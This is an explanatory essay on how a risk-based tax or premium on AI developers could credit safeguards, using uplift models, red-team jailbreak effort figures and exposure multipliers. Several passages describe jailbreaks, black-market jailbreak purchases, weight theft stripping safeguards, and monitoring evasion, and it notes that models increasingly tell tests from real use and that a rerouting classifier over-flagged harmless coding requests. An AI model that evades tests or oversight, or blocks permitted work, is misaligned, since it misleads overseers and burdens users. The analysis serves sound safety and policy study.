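# Crediting safeguards in a risk-based charge on AI developers

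## How a safeguard would lower a charge on AI risk, and why its value is hard to know

A risk-based charge is a tax, fee or insurance premium that rises with the harm the payer may cause. Economists have long recommended such charges for pollution and other activities whose costs fall on outsiders, and insurers price many policies this way. Several proposals would extend these charges to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. If such a system caused a catastrophe or made one easier, such as a biological attack, the harm would fall mostly on people with no stake in the developer and could cost far more than the developer could pay. Charging in advance puts some of that cost on the developer while it can still reduce the risk.

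A developer can add safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users send and what the model returns, or protecting the model's weights (the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned) from theft. If the charge is to follow risk, it should fall when a safeguard works, and the amount it falls by is the credit. To set the credit, someone has to estimate how much risk the safeguard removes, but there is no accident record to estimate from for catastrophes that have never happened.

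### The charge and the credit

The simplest version of the charge is a product of four terms:

charge = rate × probability × harm × (1 − effectiveness)

Probability is the yearly chance of the harmful event without the safeguards, and harm is its size in dollars. Their product is the expected harm, or unmitigated risk. (With several possible events, the unmitigated risk is the sum of their products.) Effectiveness is the share of that risk, from 0 to 1, that the safeguards remove, and the rest is the residual risk. The rate is the fraction of residual risk that the developer pays. The examples below use a rate of 1, at which the developer pays the full expected cost.

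A model with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm has an expected harm of $1 billion a year. These numbers are only illustrative and are not estimates.

Suppose first that the charge allows no credit for safeguards, so a developer that releases a model owes $1 billion whatever precautions it takes. Society would gain $500 million from a safeguard that costs $200 million a year and removes half the risk, but the developer would be $200 million poorer. The charge therefore gives the developer no reason to make a released model safer. The developer might still add the safeguard out of conviction or fear of lawsuits, and a flat charge might persuade it not to release the model at all.

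Suppose instead that the regulator credits whatever effectiveness the developer claims. The developer claims 90% and pays $100 million. If the true figure is 50%, the residual risk is $500 million, so the charge is $400 million too low. The developer's incentives are arguably a bigger problem. Raising the true figure from 50% to 60% would remove another $100 million of risk every year, but the developer would gain nothing from it. Raising the claimed figure from 90% to 95% would save it $50 million, and a better argument usually costs less than a better safeguard. Crediting claims therefore encourages compliance theater, meaning measures that satisfy an assessor without reducing risk.

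A charge can be right on average even when the regulator is unsure how effective a safeguard is. If the regulator thinks 50% and 90% are equally likely, the charge should be $300 million, the average residual risk. The problem arises when the developer chooses which evidence the regulator sees, and it is worse when effectiveness is close to 100%. Each percentage point changes the residual risk by the same $10 million, but a drop from 99% to 98% doubles it, and only a very good test can tell those two levels apart.

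### When safeguards fail together

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The November 2025 update on safeguards to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed synthesis of research, describes a layered strategy that starts with safety training, then adds filters around the deployed model and monitoring of how people use it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). One layer can catch what another misses, so the credit that the whole combination deserves depends on how the layers fail.

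Suppose two safeguards are each 90% effective on their own. If they fail independently, 10% of the risk gets past the first and 10% of that gets past the second, leaving 1% of the $1 billion, or $10 million. If they always fail together, the second adds nothing and $100 million remains. In general, the residual risk is the unmitigated risk, times the probability that the first safeguard fails, times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. An assessor who tests each safeguard separately learns nothing about that last probability.

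Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. Even a small chance of one adds a lot to the residual risk. Suppose our two safeguards share a weakness in one case out of ten and are independent in the other nine. The residual risk is then 0.1 × $100 million plus 0.9 × $10 million, or $19 million, nearly double the $10 million for full independence.

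Theft of the weights is a plausible common cause of failure. In the second edition of the same report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that thieves who obtained a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards. The stolen copy would also lack the filters and monitors that run on the developer's servers, so several layers would be lost at once. Attackers also make failures dependent by looking for weaknesses that line up across layers, whereas in the usual Swiss cheese picture of layered defense, the holes rarely line up by chance. The 2025 update cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several of them.

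Safeguards can also share an assessor. Suppose a regulator thinks each of the two safeguards may be 90% or 50% effective, with even odds. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the expected residual risk is 0.3 × 0.3 of the $1 billion, or $90 million. If the same flawed test may have overrated both, so that either both are 90% effective or both are 50%, the figure is $130 million. The safeguards fail independently in both cases, so the extra $40 million comes entirely from judging them by the same method.

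### Spending, measures or test results

A regulator who cannot observe how well a safeguard works has to base the credit on a proxy. The proxy could be money spent, measures in place or tested performance.

Spending is the easiest measure to check, since accountants can audit a safety budget, and a tax credit for safety spending would use it. It is also the measure least closely tied to risk. If two developers with the $1 billion model each spend $200 million a year on a safeguard, and one safeguard removes half the risk while the other removes a twentieth, both developers get the same credit even though their residual risks differ by $450 million. Both also have a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

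Crediting the measures a developer has in place requires a list of measures to credit. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 distinct mitigations from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and researchers. Operational processes such as testing made up 36% of them, governance 30%, and disclosure and accountability 21%. Only 12% were technical or security measures, which act directly on what a model can do or who can access it. The database records the measures that frameworks propose, but not how well they work, what they cost or how they interact. Many entries do not name the risk they address. The labels are also loose. "Red teaming" broadly means having people try to defeat a safeguard, but the methods and the people involved differ between frameworks, so a credit for it could go to a month of attacks by outside specialists or to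 an afternoon's work by the product team.

Tested performance comes closest to the term in the formula, but tests rarely produce the exact number needed. One example is developers' own reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs built to get around its safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, success rates have been falling, but an attacker with ten tries still gets through about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have a success rate of under 7%. The safeguard could therefore count as 93% or 50% effective, depending on how many tries an attacker gets before somebody notices. Converting either figure into a share of catastrophic risk also requires an estimate of how much the model's help matters to an attacker, which the uplift model for misuse covers.

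Tests also miss things. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that red-teaming results depend on the testers' skill, and that red teaming regularly fails to find weaknesses before release. They add that a safeguard that is easy to undo can create unjustified confidence in a decision to deploy. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a clean result may reflect the test setting. All of this can happen without the developer cheating. Even so, tested performance is the only one of the three that could in principle go down when a safeguard stops working, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

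### What paying for measured safety does to the rest

Even with better tests, a credit for one kind of safety work would draw effort away from other kinds, because developers have limited staff and attention.

The standard treatment of this problem is by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The principal cannot see the effort and sees only noisy signals of it, and some tasks give better signals than others. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus on the signals. The best contract then maximizes

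B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where t is the list of efforts, B their benefit to the principal and C their cost to the agent. The last term is the price of making a cautious agent live with luck: r is the agent's aversion to risk, α the list of bonus rates and Σ the noise in the signals. The catch is that the agent chooses t to suit the bonuses. In the case that Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study, the agent's cost depends only on total effort across all tasks, so a bigger bonus for one task pulls attention away from the rest.

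Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of paying teachers based on students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder. Critics would rather pay a flat salary, because they expect teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of whatever the test covers. The model shows that the critics can be right, because a flat wage can be best even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina whom officials caught in 1989 passing test answers to her classes to improve her own rating. That is fraud rather than misdirected effort, but the same bonus creates an incentive for both.

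For an AI developer, the measured task might be making a model resist a fixed set of known attacks. Unmeasured tasks would include looking for dangers that nobody has listed and listening to an engineer who has an inconvenient doubt. If a generous credit moves ten people from unmeasured to measured work, measured effectiveness rises and the charge falls, but the true risk could rise or fall.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the tasks must compete for the same people and time, but some safety work probably helps other safety work. Second, a flat wage makes sense only if the worker does a fair amount of the job without a bonus. A developer that fears lawsuits or disaster regardless of the charge resembles such a worker, so a weak credit would do little harm. But a flat charge would get no safeguards from a developer that adds them only when paid to.

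Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer alternatives to flat pay. One is to assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, with strong bonuses only for the easily measured ones. Another is to use rules: when performance is hard to assess and bonuses would mislead, limits on what the agent may do can replace them. For AI, this suggests giving credits for a few safeguards that outsiders can test and requiring the rest.

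### Where effectiveness figures come from now

Any scheme that started today would have to take its figures largely from expert judgment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a large recent collection of such judgments. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own.

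The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating those in their own field. For each risk, they spread their probabilities over five levels of severity for 2025 to 2030, under two scenarios. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the "business as usual" scenario, organizations and governments carry on as they are, with no further AI-specific mitigations. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The last column below divides one answer by the other to get an implied effectiveness.

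| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

On average, then, these experts think sensible measures would remove around half of the catastrophic risk in the worst categories, well short of 90%. The expected severity fell for all 24 risks. Even with mitigations, though, every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). A safeguard on a model would not do much about the last two.

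Putting these percentages into the charge formula would be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues describe the answers as expert belief, not as frequencies checked against events. They deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring people on numbers, and they accept that different experts may have pictured different packages of measures. The study also cannot show why the estimates for some risks fell further than others. The experts may think those risks are easier to reduce or believe that work on them is already under way, or the higher starting numbers may simply have had more room to drop. A more basic problem for crediting a developer is that the scenario covers efforts by companies and governments everywhere, so it does not isolate the share due to any one firm, let alone to one filter. The floor of 5% under every one of 24 very different risks may also reflect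 how people fill in probability scales.

The starting risk, which sets the charge before a regulator applies any discount, is even more uncertain than the discount. A 21.5% chance over five years is roughly 4.7% a year if spread evenly, compared with 0.1% in the worked example, though the 21.5% covers the whole industry and counts only damage of at least $100 billion. Forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe far more strictly, as at least 800 million deaths.

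Companies have some better evidence internally, but little that an outsider could use to compare them. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards is uncertain because there are few shared metrics and methods for evaluating how they perform in the real world. They cite an OECD analysis of 20 organizations that had reported on their own risk management. Most combined numbers with expert judgment, but few disclosed their full methods or checked systematically whether the controls on paper matched practice. The 2026 edition adds that companies' published safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, and that no standardized outside audit of those frameworks exists.

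### Why a developer's own estimate is a poor basis for a tax

With so little public evidence, a regulator might ask the developer, which is closest to the model, what it believes. Economists have a result on what happens when a Pigouvian tax depends on such an answer. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges an activity for the harm it does to others.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models one developer and N households over two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second period, it releases the product or withdraws it. Harm to others grows with the number of users, and the developer suffers it like everybody else.

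If the developer and society hold the same beliefs about the harm, a tax equal to the damage that actually occurs leads the developer to the best choice for society. If the developer is more optimistic, that tax fails, because an optimist expects a small bill and releases products that society would hold back. The regulator could instead tax the expected damage in advance. In the second period the right tax per user is then

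N × Eˢ + (Eˢ − Eᵈ)

where Eˢ is the harm that society expects each user to impose on each person, and Eᵈ is the harm that the developer expects. The first part covers the damage to the households. The part in brackets makes up for the developer underrating its own share of the damage. In the first period the tax needs yet another correction, since an optimist also expects too much from a trial. Both corrections require the regulator to know Eᵈ. If the regulator asks, the developer will pretend to be gloomier than it is, because pessimists pay less.

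Guerreiro and colleagues show that when beliefs stay private, no single tax rate per user produces the right size of trial for every type of developer. Two orders do work together: the regulator sets the size of the trial, or waives it, and then approves or withdraws the product based on the result. The regulator can in effect impose the same choice of trial size through a tax that jumps sharply at that choice, either by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from it or by paying a large enough subsidy to those that make it.

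The model's developers are more optimistic than society but not better informed, and society's beliefs serve as the standard of what is best. The results of a trial are also visible to everyone. The model therefore does not quite show that taxes fail when developers know more than regulators. It also includes no safeguards, since the developer can only change how many people use the product.

The incentive to misreport does carry over. To lower its bill, a developer in the model feigns pessimism, and a developer under a credit would overstate how well its safeguards work. The remedy, a test that the regulator orders and can see, carries over less completely. Such a test is clearly better evidence than a developer's word, but the model assumes that its findings can be trusted, which is in doubt for AI safeguards.

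### What the law requires so far

Current law makes developers describe their safeguards and, in places, defend them. It does not put a price on them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the framework must cover the use of third parties to assess how effective mitigations are. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* adds that it must cover how the developer weighs the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.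 These penalties apply only to violations, so a developer that complies pays nothing, however large its residual risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires published safety protocols and incident reports.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, has them compare their risk with acceptance criteria that they set in advance, and leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin must allow for doubt about how well mitigations work, including the chance that somebody circumvents or deactivates them, and find that developers often leave it out. With a margin, a developer in the worked example that claimed 90% effectiveness would have to count its residual risk as more than $100 million. But the Code also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate"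 or "critical", which a regulator cannot multiply by a rate.

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a charge on AI developers in proportion to their estimated catastrophic risk. The binding measures that Bengio and colleagues describe in February 2026, in the European Union, South Korea and California, impose duties such as transparency, risk management and incident reporting, but no tax or premium scaled to risk. Bengio and colleagues surveyed AI governance, not tax or insurance law, so they could have missed a narrower levy.

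## Safeguards against misuse of a released model

A model that can help a virologist or a security engineer can also help somebody who wants to start an epidemic or break into a bank. Developers use a fairly standard set of safeguards to prevent such misuse. Researchers have proposed two ways to turn tests of these safeguards into the kind of number needed to calculate the charge.

### The usual safeguards

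In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a set of safeguards that they expect leading companies to use. The developer first trains the model to refuse requests that could contribute to large-scale harm, which is called refusal training. The developer then adds classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request and each answer, block whatever looks harmful and log the incident.

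Other measures make repeated attempts at misuse harder. A user who repeatedly sends suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks, which banks call know-your-customer (KYC) checks, make it harder to come back under another name. The developer also pays bounties for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards. In the example, it also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur might pay. It then patches the system every 24 hours by retraining the model and the classifiers on any jailbreaks found.

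A developer can also limit the most dangerous capabilities to approved users, such as university virologists. An open-weight model is one whose weights are public. Anyone who downloads one can disable the classifiers and cheaply remove the refusal training, as a thief with stolen weights can, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The developer cannot patch the downloaded copies either.

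### From testers' hours to expected harm

Even an attacker who can get past a safeguard loses time doing it, and some will run out of time or patience. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, propose an "uplift model" that quantifies that loss. Uplift here means the risk that an AI assistant adds to what people could do without it. They designed the model for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level, but setting a charge would require the same output.

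The developer first pays a red team to test the safeguards. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would want. Each tester tries to get those requests answered, in any order, and graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The results give a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

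Account bans need separate treatment, because testers who keep losing their accounts get little testing done. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, instead of actually banning them, and adds hours to their totals. To work out how many hours to add, another team tries to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

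The next inputs are two estimates from experts on the threat. The time-cost curve, p(t), is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t on the project. The willingness to spend time, f(t), describes how long different attackers would keep going. The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The risk per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

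where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The integral is just the average chance of success across all attempts.

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with them. Experts estimate p(t) for the world without the assistant, and they use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate it for the unprotected assistant. The red team's curves supply the rest:

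p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has made, Q is the number made per day, and E(r) is the time the attacker loses getting around the safeguards. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take E(r) longer and give the attacker the same chance of success.

The uplift of the protected assistant is R_post − R_none, which in a charge would be the residual risk. The unmitigated risk would be R_pre − R_none, so

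effectiveness = (R_pre − R_post) / (R_pre − R_none)

In a hypothetical example, novices make ten attempts a year, and each success causes $10 billion in harm. Their average chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant, 1% with an unprotected assistant and 0.4% with a protected one, so the risks are $100 million, $1 billion and $400 million a year. The developer therefore adds $900 million of risk without safeguards and $300 million with them, which makes the safeguards 67% effective. A regulator who forgot to subtract the risk that exists without the assistant would calculate 60% effectiveness and overcharge the developer by $100 million.

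The estimate soon goes out of date, because after release many more people look for jailbreaks and anyone can share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing for as long as the model is in use. The testers may spend months on one approach, and they search the internet and black markets as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

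They check whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers still need time to finish their projects. They call the month arbitrary and acknowledge that it would be far too slow for harm an attacker could cause within days.

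### What the uplift model assumes

The result depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say openly that some are false, though they think a developer could set all of them cautiously:

- A novice can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on the attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
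- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and simply take longer.
- Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed looks doubtful, since a capable assistant might lead people to try who otherwise never would have. Attempts also stop being independent when somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, because it makes every attempt under way easier at once. This common-cause failure across attackers is a good reason to keep testing after release.

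The model assumes that attackers persist with the same requests, which can make the estimated uplift negative. Under this assumption, if safeguards were strong enough, attackers would waste nearly all their time on the assistant, and the formula would rate the protected assistant as safer than no assistant at all. Real attackers would presumably give up and go back to the internet, so a regulator using the model should treat any negative estimate as zero.

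The example calls for the testers to be skilled contractors who receive a bonus for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer, since shareholders might not want to delay a release. A charge would give the developer a reason to want a weak red team, because every extra hour on the curve would lower its bill. The regulator would therefore have to choose the testers, or at least check their record against other systems.

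Even then, the experts' estimates of a, D, p(t) and f(t) would remain judgments about events that have never happened. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none.

### Why 40 times the effort is not one fortieth of the risk

AISI has published some figures on the effort needed to break safeguards. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, and they have found one in every system they have tested. The answers they extract are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

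The work needed to get past safeguards has increased a lot, however. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a jailbreak that was already public. Getting past the later system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI describes this as a 40-fold rise in expert effort.

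In the uplift model, risk depends on how the time an attacker loses compares with the time they were going to spend anyway, which is at least two weeks. A regulator who instead assumed that risk was inversely proportional to effort would put the later system's risk at one fortieth of the earlier system's and cut the charge by 97.5%.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much of an attacker's original chance of success remains. We assume that two weeks is 80 working hours and that a longer attempt takes 400. We also assume that the chance of success is proportional to the time the attacker has left after getting past the safeguards, and that the attacker has no chance without the model.

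| Time lost to the safeguards | 80-hour attempt | 400-hour attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, once | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 7 hours, once | 91% | 98% |
| 70 hours, once | 12.5% | 82.5% |
| 7 hours of every 8-hour day | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Going from 10 minutes to 7 hours removes about 9% of the risk from the shortest attempts and 2% from the longer ones. This improvement would justify only a small credit.

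The credit could be much larger, as the lower rows show. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. If a novice took ten times as long, which is a guess, the 7 hours would become 70 and most short attempts would fail. But a novice who finds the jailbreak online needs no skill.

Patching could matter even more. The last row assumes that the developer fixes each jailbreak within a day and that the attacker must then spend another 7 hours finding a new one before doing any useful work, although the 7-hour figure measures only the first jailbreak. The same laboratory result could therefore support a credit of 9% or 87.5%, depending on how quickly the developer notices and fixes a jailbreak.

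There are other reasons to be cautious about the 40-fold figure. AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended areas. AISI often found the same system's safeguards much easier to break on other subjects, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. More capable models were hardly any more robust (R² = 0.097 across the models compared), and AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much work developers put into their defenses. A credit would therefore have to be specific to a model and a type of misuse.

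Private testers report their results in other units. FAR.AI, a research organization, estimated what an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. That is under 1% of the $30,000 that a novice in the uplift model may have.

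The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that safeguards fail within one attempt. In November 2026 it put this at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. As with prompt injection, the chance of failure grows with the number of attempts. At 1.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 50 independent attempts is about 50%. Hours, dollars and failure rates are all evidence of a safeguard's strength, but converting any of them into a share of risk requires a further model.

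### The exposure multiplier

The uplift model covers one kind of attacker taking one route. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach to cyberattacks. It estimates the extra harm a model would cause if anyone could use it through a public API, the interface through which customers send requests to a developer's servers. It then multiplies that estimate by a factor that depends on how the developer actually releases the model.

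For each type of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts per year, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. AI-enabled harm is the increase in that product, summed over all types. The release condition, r, then enters as a multiplier:

harm under r = s_r × harm with public access

Anterola and colleagues call s_r the exposure scalar. It is 1 for public access by definition, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. In the terms of a charge, a safeguard's effectiveness is 1 − s_r. They break the multiplier down further for each type of attacker:

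s = A × C × T × D + L

A stands for attackers' access to the model, C for how much of its capability they retain, T for how much they can use it, and D for how often monitoring fails to catch them. L is leakage, which would include theft of the model's weights.

To get a dollar figure, they start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack and estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, would add. For stolen passwords, they assume 80 million attacks a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate on the extra attacks and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $19.2 billion a year. The total for public access is $67.9 billion a year.

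The most exposure that would keep harm within a benchmark follows by division:

s_max = benchmark / harm with public access = $1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure to meet a $1 billion benchmark, and about 99.3% to meet a $500 million one. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, but the comparison is loose because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the exposure estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

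Anterola and colleagues also supply multipliers for several ways of releasing a model:

| Release condition | Exposure relative to public access | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for trusted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | near 0 | under $0.01 billion |

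On these numbers, filters earn a credit of about 42% and trusted access more than 99%. But the multipliers are Anterola and colleagues' own starting guesses, with no source behind them. They warn that the calculation shows what a release condition would need to achieve, not that any existing regime achieves it. They treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors.

The target also depends on the estimate of total cybercrime, and the two ends of the confidence interval would put it at about 7.4% and 0.74%. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders, so it probably overestimates the harm from common crimes such as phishing.

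For a charge on *catastrophic* risk, the mix of attackers is probably a bigger concern. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common, low-skill crime, and only about $0.25 billion comes from the most capable attackers, including states. Trusted access looks so effective partly because Anterola and colleagues assume that identity checks keep out nearly all low-skill criminals. They set the multiplier at 9%, six times the target, for state attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers, so a regulator worried mainly about attacks on power grids could not use the 99% figure.

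The formula for s still helps show where safeguards might fall short. Suppose a program for trusted customers cuts attackers' access to 10% of the public level and its monitoring misses 10% of misuse, while capability and speed of use stay the same. The product is 1%, which meets the target. If leakage adds another 1%, the total is 2%, which exceeds the target. Once leakage alone reaches 1.5%, no improvement in filtering or identity checks can make up for it. As with any layered safeguards, each factor also has to take the others into account, because an attacker who takes over a trusted customer's account gets past the identity check and may also look less suspicious to the monitors.

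An auditor would have to measure each part. Anterola and colleagues ask for the rate at which identity checks accept people they should reject, how often users bypass monitoring, and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. They also want evidence on hijacked accounts, the security of the weights, and purchases through intermediaries. They note that some of these figures may not be public. No current body can compel such audits and impose consequences across companies when a developer's claims lack support.

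### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic released models with similar capabilities under different conditions. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, who could use it to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers exploited them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's Silent Safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that this arrangement let Anthropic see how partners used the model.

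There was good reason for caution, because Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 runs, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never did. But Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for cyber risk, so nothing in the policy triggered its safeguards. Under a charge, a restriction like this would have earned a credit, perhaps a large one, but only if someone had audited it.

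In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public. Classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). When they flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told of the switch.

Rerouting is easier to price than a refusal, at least in principle. If the classifiers catch a share c of harmful requests, and the weaker model gives a share w of the stronger model's uplift, rerouting removes

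c × (1 − w)

of the risk. With invented values of 95% for c and 20% for w, that is 76%. A determined attacker would rephrase requests until one got through, so c has to come from adversarial tests and not from ordinary traffic.

Anthropic's own description implies a much higher figure. *Redeploying Fable 5*, which the company published after temporarily withdrawing the model, says that the safeguards Fable 5 launched with leave it with none of the unique offensive cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards. This amounts to claiming that the safeguards are nearly 100% effective against the additional risk. FAR.AI found that Fable 5 withstood its testers' attacks, which supports the claim for attackers who make no more effort than those testers did. The redeployed model's new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. That burden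 falls on customers, and a credit would encourage developers to accept more of it.

The safeguards also made the model harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully test the model because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anyone setting a credit would need access to the model with and without its safeguards, under terms that keep the test questions private.

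### How large the risk was to begin with

The credit for rerouting also depends on whether the regulator counts the harm from all AI assistance as the unmitigated risk, or only the harm each new model adds. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, a public model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly by helping with fraud and other common crimes. If Opus 4.8 were such a model, perfect rerouting would reduce the total harm from $67.9 billion to $49.9 billion and deserve a 27% credit. But if Opus 4.8 was already on sale and the regulator charged only for added harm, Fable 5 could add only the remaining $18 billion. Perfect rerouting would remove all of it and deserve a 100% credit.

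A similar problem arises when other companies catch up. AISI cites outside estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. Once an equally capable open model is available, an attacker has little need to break a closed model's safeguards, and the harm those safeguards prevent falls toward zero. AISI therefore presents safeguards as a way to give defenders time to prepare. A credit for misuse safeguards should probably shrink as that time runs out, and so should the developer's unmitigated risk.

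For biological weapons, the evidence on the starting risk is weaker still. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method there and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. They divide an attack into stages, each with its own chance of success, and multiply the chances together. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, while others depend on physical materials and hands-on skill. If those remain very unlikely to succeed, even a large improvement in planning leaves the overall chance small. But expected harm still rises in proportion. If AI doubles the chance of success at one stage, it doubles the overall chance and so accounts for half of the resulting risk. When an attack could kill millions of people, that half is worth paying to remove even if the risk is tiny.

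Experiments with people give mixed results. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with access to leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but they may simply have been more motivated.

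*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a more direct test, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The results are compatible, because writing a workable plan is only one part of carrying it out. If the trial is the better guide, those models gave novices little uplift, so their safeguards could remove little risk. A charge based on the trial would be low with or without a credit. But a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and a modest effect on the risk of a catastrophe could still be worth a great deal of money. Developers have also released much stronger models since then.

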